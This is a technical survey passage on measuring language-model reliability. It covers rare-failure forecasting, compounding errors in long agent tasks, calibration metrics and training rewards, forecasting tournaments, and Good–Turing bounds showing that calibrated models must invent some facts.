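A tester can often compute the probability that a language model will respond to a prompt with a bad output, even when the model does not produce that output in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the prompt's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured it for a small set of prompts and extrapolated from the highest values to estimate the highest value in a much larger set.

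The extrapolation comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel shape. They turned each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

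ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

If one prompt in n scores above ψ, the left side is −ln n. Solving for p shows that −ln p falls as a power of n.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, it falls to 2.67 at one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 at one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then elicit the bad output about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for the worst of 1,000.

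Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The Gumbel forecast was off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler forecast, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. The Gumbel forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a minority of very large errors must have raised its average. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and this happened 34% of the time with the Gumbel forecast and 72% of the time with the simpler one.

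Most of these tests used the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The forecasts extended to at most about a thousand times the size of the test, while a widely used model may receive billions of prompts.

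The test prompts and the later prompts also came from the same source. Suppose the forecast correctly puts the failure rate for ordinary prompts at one in 100,000. If 1% of traffic then comes from attackers whose prompts cause a failure one time in 100, the overall rate becomes 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1.1 in 10,000, which is eleven times the forecast. The line fitted to ordinary prompts does not account for this increase. A developer who estimates the rate for each group separately can recompute the total when the groups' shares of traffic change, but this does not help with kinds of prompts that nobody has tested.

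### Making rare failures common

Another approach is to change the prompts so that failures become common, then correct for the change. This is importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of prompt x in normal use and q(x) its probability in the altered test. Then

P(failure) = average, over prompts drawn from q, of [p(x)/q(x)] × [1 if x causes a failure, otherwise 0]

Suppose a model fails exactly when a prompt contains a string that appears in one prompt in a million. A tester who inserts the string into half of 100 prompts sees about 50 failures. Each failure is weighted by the string's normal frequency divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002. The weighted average over all 100 prompts is then about one in a million, with a standard error of about a tenth of that. With ordinary sampling, the tester would need about a million prompts to see one failure.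 But the tester has to find the string before using this method, and if none of the test prompts contain it, the estimate is zero.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate how often a tiny language model, given random strings of tokens, would rank a particular rare token as the most likely next one. The models had one, two or four layers. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running 4.3 billion inputs for each model and type of string. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model. The two importance sampling methods searched for inputs that produce the target token by using gradients, which show how changing an input token would change the target's score.

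Both methods that rely on finding triggering inputs beat one that needs none. That method splits the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) into two parts, which it assumes are independent, and combines parts from different inputs to turn n real samples into n² artificial ones. Wu and Hilton still see a use for methods that don't need a triggering input, because some triggers are practically impossible to find. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash, an input that gives a chosen output would be practically impossible to find, but the output's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

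Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton had scored estimates with a loss that is infinite at zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in real use. Parulekar and Liu proposed a loss that stays finite and a new estimator based on splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has occurred.

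The best estimator depends on how heavily the loss penalises underestimates and overestimates. Wu and Hilton's loss is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. This loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The recombination method can do better under a loss like this because it tends to overestimate. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both kinds of error about equally, splitting did better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third.

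These experiments covered single output tokens from very small models, whereas developers worry about long answers and actions. One advantage of importance sampling is that a tester can reweight the old samples when the mix of prompts changes, because the formula contains p(x). The tester must know the new probabilities, and q must have included the prompts that have become common.

### Errors that compound

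A small error rate per step can make failure likely over a long task. If each of 100 steps succeeds independently with probability 0.99, all of them succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), Yann LeCun and others have argued that models which write one token at a time are therefore bound to fail on long outputs. The argument assumes that every step has the same error rate, errors are independent, and no error is repaired.

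Suppose instead that half of all tasks have a step reliability of 1 and the other half 0.98. The average step is still 99% reliable, but the share of 100-step tasks that succeed is (1 + 0.98¹⁰⁰)/2, or 57%, because all the failures occur in the harder half. Variation between steps within a task does not have this effect. If every task has 50 perfect steps and 50 with reliability 0.98, the success rate is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%.

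This weakens the alternative that *Beyond Exponential Decay* offers, in which a few "key tokens" carry most of the risk. With k key tokens among n, the probability of a correct output is about

(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the two error rates. For 1,000 tokens, with 10 key tokens at 1% and the rest at 0.001%, this gives 90%. But the average error rate is then only 0.011%, and giving every token that rate also yields 90%. The improvement comes from the lower average. Long outputs do better under this model only if key tokens become a smaller share of the text as it grows.

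Self-correction makes a bigger difference. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) repeats the claim that a model cannot roll back an early error. A model writing token by token indeed cannot delete what it has written, but it can write that an earlier line was wrong and continue from the corrected value. Suppose a correct solution goes wrong with probability e at each step, and a wrong one gets back on track with probability r. After n steps the solution is correct with probability

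r/(e+r) + [e/(e+r)] × (1−e−r)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and no repair, the probability of success at 100 steps is 37%. With r = 0.01 it is 57%, and with r = 0.2 it is 95% and barely falls as the task gets longer. Some errors are permanent, however, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If one error in ten is permanent, the probability of success after n steps is at most 0.999ⁿ, which is 90% at 100 steps and 37% at 1,000. A constant rate of permanent errors still makes a long enough task likely to fail, but possibly at a far greater length than the original argument implies.

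In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the compounding formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete. A model with step reliability p completes tasks of length ln(s)/ln(p) with success rate s. At 99% reliability it completes 69 steps half the time, and at 99.9% it completes 693. They tested real models by supplying a dictionary that assigned numbers to words and asking for a running total as new words arrived, a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models fell below 50% within 15 turns when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

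Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation history, later answers became less accurate. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps at once, while its reasoning counterpart R1 completed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. The results from these 2025 models rule out a ceiling of around a hundred steps for models that write one token at a time.

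### Failure rates over the course of a task

An agent is a model that carries out a task through actions such as running code. Its steps are hard to count, so the evaluator METR measures a task's length by the time a person needs for it, and reports the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, given that it has not failed yet. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope:

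P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. It reaches 80% success on tasks of ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 hours, about 19 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of under a minute. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is 0.25 instead of 0.32, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

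Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a later analysis that fitted a more flexible curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), to METR's data. A κ of 1 means a constant hazard, and a κ below 1 means a hazard that falls over time. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the fitted κ was 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

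Zhao shows that such curves cannot establish a falling hazard, and the mixture of easy and hard tasks above illustrates why. Across all those tasks, the failure rate starts at 1% per step. After 100 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, so 88% of the surviving tasks are easy and the failure rate has dropped to 0.23%, even though no individual task became safer as it went on. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that when METR's success curve declines gradually enough, it is consistent with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

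### Succeeding on every attempt

Repeated runs of the same task supply some of the missing information. If a task has success probability p on each independent run, all k runs succeed with probability pᵏ. The average of pᵏ over tasks is called pass^k. A different metric, pass@k, is the average over tasks of 1 − (1−p)ᵏ, the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds.

An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task on every run has a pass^5 (all five runs succeed) of 33% and a pass@5 (at least one run succeeds) of 99.97%. An agent that always solves 80% of tasks and never solves the others scores 80% on both. To estimate pass^k without bias, researchers take every possible group of k runs on a task and calculate the fraction in which all k runs succeeded. Four successes in five runs give 6 all-successful pairs out of 10, so the estimate for k = 2 is 0.6. Squaring the observed success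 rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

Under a constant hazard, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same difficulty per minute. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the length at which a single run succeeds half the time. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the four-run length was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4, which suggests a rising hazard. In Zhao's own reanalysis, none of the main tests found a falling hazard. When Zhao compared only runs from separate batches, the results excluded a constant or falling hazard for all five leading models in METR's older data and three of five in the newer data.

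This conclusion assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the assumption on chains of simple arithmetic from Raju and Netrapalli's *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (2026), which attributes errors on such tasks to small inaccuracies that build up inside the model until they cross a threshold. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. A later experiment traced most of this effect to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task was extended to 96 steps. METR's data are therefore not enough to determine whether agents become more error-prone as they work or whether longer tasks are harder from the start. Zhao suggests that benchmarks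 record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, which would make the assumption testable.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general assistant problems and 26 customer service cases. They scored consistency on each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 when all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.36 when four of the five have the same outcome. Average consistency was low for every model, and models solved far more tasks in at least one of k runs (pass@k) than in all k (pass^k). Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than an overall reliability score that also covered rephrased instructions, tool faults and the agents' confidence in their own success. Smaller models were often at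 least as consistent as larger ones.

The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so those models' variation came from other sources, such as rounding differences on shared servers. Five runs give only a rough measure for any one task. A task with a true success probability of 0.5 scores 0.2 on average over five runs, but would score zero with unlimited runs. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the required reliability should depend on whether a person checks the work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of requests may be a useful assistant, but if it works unsupervised and its failures are independent, it would complete ten requests in a row only 35% of the time.

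## Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

An error rate describes a whole set of answers, but someone relying on a single answer wants the probability that this one is right. Confidence is a number from 0 to 1, stated by a model or computed from it, that stands for this probability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

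P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration depends on the population of questions, so a model can be calibrated on one population and not on another. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, and answers 95% of questions about common facts correctly but only 65% of those about obscure facts. It is perfectly calibrated on an even mix of the two, but its confidence is off by 15 points on either kind alone.

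### Measuring the gap

Take 100 answers at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 8 | 0.4 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, and a calibrated model's points fall on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.9 lies below the diagonal (overconfidence), the point for 0.6 lies on it, and the point for 0.3 lies above it (underconfidence). The diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, so a large gap may come from only a few answers.

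The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For the table this is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.07.

The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If all 100 answers go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.69 and the accuracy is 0.66, so the ECE falls to 0.03. It falls because the overconfidence at 0.9 partly cancels the underconfidence at 0.3. Merging only the 0.9 and 0.6 groups leaves the ECE at 0.07, since neither group is underconfident. Small bins can inflate the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model gives answers at confidence 0.8 and each bin holds ten of them, a bin's accuracy differs from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average through chance alone,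 which produces an ECE of about 0.10. With 1,000 answers per bin, this false error shrinks to about 0.01.

Researchers choose different bins when they calculate ECE. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used ten bins of equal width and warned that ECE is sensitive to the choice of bins. ECE figures from two papers are hard to compare unless their bins and sample sizes are similar.

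### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule avoids bins by giving each answer its own penalty. Let q be the confidence, and let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The two most common rules are

Brier score = (q − a)²

logarithmic score = −ln q if the answer is right, −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong

Lower values are better for both scores, and reversing the sign makes higher values better. The Brier score is named after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts.

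Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p, so stating the honest probability gives the lowest expected penalty. The logarithmic score has the same property. Its expected penalty, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), has slope −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property proper.

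Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty is the distance |q − a|, a forecaster with a 70% chance of being right expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

The two proper scoring rules differ most on confident mistakes. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 99.9% confidence, the Brier penalty barely changes, while the logarithmic penalty rises to 6.9 and can grow without limit as confidence approaches 100%.

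### What the Brier score contains

The algebra above also splits the average Brier score into three parts. Within a group of answers that share a confidence, the average score is (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Averaging over groups and rearranging gives

Brier = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it measures how well the confidence levels separate better answers from worse ones. Uncertainty is overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy), so changing the stated confidence cannot reduce it.

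For the data in the table, the calibration term is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.007. Overall accuracy is 0.66, so the uncertainty term is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244. The resolution term is 0.5 × 0.14² + 0.3 × 0.06² + 0.2 × 0.26² = 0.0244. The Brier score is therefore 0.007 − 0.0244 + 0.2244 = 0.207.

A model that gave the same 100 answers but always stated 66% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Its confidence would be useless for finding errors because it would be the same for every answer, giving a resolution of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. The model in the table has a worse ECE, 0.07, but a better AUROC, 0.68, and a better Brier score, 0.207 compared with 0.224. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence will help anyone decide which answers to check.

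### Three sources of confidence

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. The pretraining objective is the logarithmic score, which rewards accurate token probabilities. Calibration does not prevent mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove that a well-trained base model must still make some. Token probabilities are hard to interpret when an answer can be worded in many ways, because its probability is divided among the wordings. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem by offering lettered options and measuring the probability of each letter. In this format, the largest of their base models, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated across a wide range of multiple-choice tests. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, so the good result depended on the format.

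Further training can undo this calibration. The best-known example is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, based on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The base model's points lay almost on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. After reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce answers that earn a high reward, the ECE was 0.074. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar change in their own models and were not surprised, because such training concentrates probability on the answers that earn the most reward.

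Reasoning at length before answering also distorts a model's confidence. The model has usually settled on the answer by the time it writes it down, so the final tokens get a high probability whether or not the answer is correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The answer probabilities were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36, but they still ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, the best of any method tested there.

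In very small models, confidence may not even rank right answers above wrong ones. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that models with at most about a billion parameters gave nearly every answer token a probability above 0.999, whether the answer was right or wrong. The evidence is weak. Each test had only 20 to 50 questions, and several models scored between 0% and 10% on a two-option test, which suggests that the software often failed to parse their answers.

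The second source is the model's judgement of its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled an answer, put it back into the prompt as a proposed answer, and asked the model whether it was true or false. They called the probability the model assigned to "true" P(True). P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without worked examples in the prompt, but reasonably calibrated with 20. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped on short-answer questions, but less on long answers such as computer programs.

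They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. A predictor trained only on trivia was well calibrated on new trivia questions, but its calibration transferred to arithmetic much less well than its ability to separate easier questions from harder ones. On arithmetic, its AUROC was 0.93 and its Brier score was 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to its training lowered the Brier score to 0.042 and raised the AUROC only to 0.99.

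Confidence stated in words is the third source, and the only one available for every commercial model, because many providers do not release token probabilities. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters output near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when prompted simply for a percentage. Information about accuracy may still exist inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pattern in the internal activations that tracks accuracy well and is almost unrelated to the pattern behind the stated number. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the first pattern lowered the calibration error in every model tested.

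### Stated confidence in larger models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none of them among the leading models of late 2026. They wrote 200 private four-option questions in equal numbers on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not have learned, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a percentage. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, and the worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

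The researchers treat the lowest Brier score as the best calibration, but the score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Varying its confidence lowered its score by 0.04. The volunteer answered about 70% correctly and would have scored about 0.21 with constant confidence, but varying it lowered the score by about 0.10. The volunteer was less accurate than Gemini but much better at signalling which answers were likely to be wrong.

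Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence. A score above 0.1875 does not prove miscalibration, because a model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is calibrated and scores 0.25. But no calibrated forecaster can score above 0.25, which is the largest possible value of the uncertainty term. Flash-Lite scored 0.367, so it was miscalibrated, and the researchers traced most of the problem to severe overconfidence on the spatial and book questions.

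Larger models had lower Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 did better with a standard amount of reasoning (0.117) than with little (0.141). Increasing the reasoning further did not improve the score (0.121). Newer models were not reliably better, since Flash-Lite scored worse than Google's previous generation. The test is small, and one person wrote all the questions, a quarter of which had answers unavailable to any model. Those questions make good resolution easier to achieve than on an ordinary benchmark, because a model only has to identify them and lower its confidence.

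### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Recalibration adjusts the confidence values without changing the model. The simplest method, histogram binning, replaces each bin's confidence with the accuracy measured for that bin on a separate set of labelled answers. In the table, 0.9 becomes 0.8 and 0.3 becomes 0.4. The Brier score falls from 0.207 to 0.200, but the AUROC stays at 0.68 because the answers' ranking by confidence is unchanged.

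Guo and colleagues popularised a calibration method with a single adjustable number. They had found that a 5-layer image classifier from the 1990s was well calibrated, but a more accurate 110-layer one was clearly overconfident. They argued that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by becoming more confident, and that this added confidence is not justified on new images. In one training run, the network's probabilities on test images got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

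Their remedy, temperature scaling, adjusts the network's output probabilities with the same temperature formula used for sampling text. Researchers choose the temperature T that minimises the logarithmic score on labelled examples kept out of training. If we treat each confidence in the table as a choice between "right" and "wrong", T = 1.5 changes 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.81, 0.57 and 0.36. The ECE falls from 0.07 to about 0.02, though the middle group, whose confidence had exactly matched its accuracy, is now slightly underconfident. Accuracy does not change because the most likely option stays the same.

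Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which corrects confidence with a single number, T, often worked better than more flexible methods. It is arguably still the most common approach, according to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), and overconfident networks typically need a T above 1. In Kadavath and colleagues' experiment with models after reinforcement learning, setting T to 2.5 largely repaired calibration on three tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that changing T cannot fix.

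Recalibration assumes that the labelled examples resemble the questions users will ask later. It also cannot create resolution. If a model's confidence is 100% for every answer, the best possible correction replaces 100% with the average accuracy, which produces the calibrated but useless forecaster described above.

### Rewarding calibration during training

Standard reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by stating 100% every time. Damani and colleagues had the model write a confidence q after its answer and subtracted the Brier score from the reward:

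reward = a − (q − a)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For any answer, this is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² is largest for the answer most likely to be right, the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer in order to state its confidence more accurately.

The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one causes the same problem, even if the correctness term is kept. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, gets 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 gets 0.

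Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test in which each question comes with several paragraphs of text. From each question they removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, so that some questions were much harder than others. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other tests of trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

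| Training | Test | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Correctness only | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness and Brier | HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| None (base model) | Six other tests | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | Six other tests | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
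| Correctness and Brier | Six other tests | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

In both rows for the correctness reward, the Brier score and the ECE equal the share of wrong answers, and the AUROC is 0.50. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would produce the same results. The new reward lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. Always stating 62% confidence would have lowered the Brier score to about 0.235, so most of the improvement to 0.21 came from lowering the general level of confidence. The model also learned to distinguish some of its right answers from its wrong ones, which raised the AUROC to 0.69.

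Outside HotpotQA, the ECE was less than half that of ordinary training but still large, at 0.21. On these other tests, the stated confidences for several conflicting answers sampled for the same question often added up to more than 1, although at most one of the answers could be right. A separate model trained to predict errors did almost as well on HotpotQA (ECE 0.07) but worse elsewhere (ECE 0.24, AUROC 0.58).

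Training on mathematics gave a similar result. The ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics problems and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. A variant first trained on 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty had an ECE of 0.18 on other subjects, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary training.

Changing the reward reduced error more than changing the instructions. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only reduced the HotpotQA error from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the model trained with the new reward reached 0.09 even without that step. These results all come from one small model. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by using the same kind of reward and having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as its answer.

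### Questions without an answer yet

On most benchmarks, a model may have seen the answers during training, which can make its confidence look more justified than it would be on new questions. Forecasting future events avoids this problem. The company Metaculus runs tournaments in which people and language-model bots assign probabilities to future outcomes, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The bots typically search the news and combine several forecasts.

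Metaculus compares two forecasters by taking 100 times the difference between their logarithmic scores. If the bots gave an event a 60% chance, the professionals gave it 66%, and the event happens, the bots' score on that question is 100 × ln(0.60/0.66), or −9.5.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 per question against a team of ten professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025 the score was −20.03, meaning that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did. In summer 2026 they gave it about 0.3% more. The p-value for the summer 2026 difference is 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the result is compatible with a lead of roughly six points for either side. The ForecastBench team, which runs another test on unresolved questions, reported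 in July 2026 that AI models had likely reached parity with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

A logarithmic score combines calibration with resolution, so equal scores do not show that the bots and professionals were equally well calibrated. One team could have had better information but slightly exaggerated its probabilities, while the other had worse information but was better calibrated. The result also applies only to the combined forecast of ten selected bots. Four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

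## What can be proved about a model's error rate

A test set measures a model's errors on particular questions. A mathematical proof can bound its error rate without graded answers, using only facts about the training data and the training objective. Lower and upper bounds prove that the error rate is at least or at most a given value. The best-known lower bound shows that a calibrated base model, one whose probabilities match its training text, must invent certain kinds of facts at a predictable rate.

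### The probability of something new

A birdwatcher records ten birds: four sparrows, three robins, a wren, a finch and a heron. The missing mass is the probability that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from the counts, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of observations, here 3/10.

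The estimate works because of a near-coincidence between two sums. A species with probability p is absent from n observations with probability (1−p)ⁿ, and it appears exactly once with probability np(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding over all species gives

expected missing mass = Σ p(1−p)ⁿ

expected number of species seen once, divided by n = Σ p(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹

The sums differ only in the exponent, so the expected value of the estimate is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 observations. The birdwatcher can compute the estimate without knowing how many species exist.

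A sample of ten birds gives only a rough estimate of the missing mass. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses a guarantee that holds for any distribution. With 99% probability, the estimate is within 7.3 percentage points of the missing mass after 10,000 observations and within 0.7 points after a million.

### Calibrated models and one-off facts

Kalai and Vempala apply the Good–Turing estimate to facts instead of species. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. Such a fact can't be derived from a rule, so a model can learn it only from training data that states it. For facts like this, the Good–Turing estimate is the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples.

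The proof assumes training data that are as favourable to the model as possible. The documents are independent draws from a fixed source, each contains at most one such fact, and none contains a falsehood. The proof also assumes that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that the training data contain no hint about which unseen statements are true.

Calibration here concerns whole statements rather than answers to questions. A model is calibrated if, for every group of statements to which it gives the same probability, the total probability it gives the group equals the group's share of real text. Miscalibration measures how far the model is from this, on a scale from 0 to 1.

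The argument is then short. Facts absent from the training data make up a share of real text equal to the missing mass. A calibrated model must give unseen statements about that much probability. It has no way to tell the true ones from the false ones, and almost all of them are false, so almost all of this probability goes to falsehoods. With probability at least 1 − a, over the random choice of facts and training data,

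error rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − (3/a) × (true statements / false statements) − √(6 ln(6/a)/n)

If half of all lunch reports in the training data appear exactly once (a singleton rate of one half), a calibrated model invents about half of the lunches it reports. A model that only repeats its training sentences never errs, but it assigns no probability to unseen facts. Its miscalibration is therefore at least the missing mass, the true probability of those unseen facts, and this miscalibration cancels the singleton rate in the bound.

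This lower bound cannot be much higher in general. Kalai and Vempala construct a model that picks a random unseen statement with probability equal to the singleton rate and otherwise repeats a random training fact. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is at most the singleton rate.

The title of Kalai and Vempala's "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" is stronger than the paper's theorem. They write that the result should not be taken to mean hallucination is inevitable, since training after pretraining can reduce errors by giving up some calibration.

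### From classifying statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to prompts, abstentions and all kinds of errors. They show that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it.

Let p be the distribution of training text, which contains no errors, and p̂ the model's distribution. As before, V is the set of valid texts and E the set of errors, with sizes |V| and |E|. Suppose half the items in a test are texts drawn from p and half are errors drawn uniformly from E. The language model can be used as a classifier that accepts a text x as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong.

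Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so accepting one adds that much to the misclassification rate. The rule accepts only texts that the model generates with probability above 1/|E|, which is twice that amount. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

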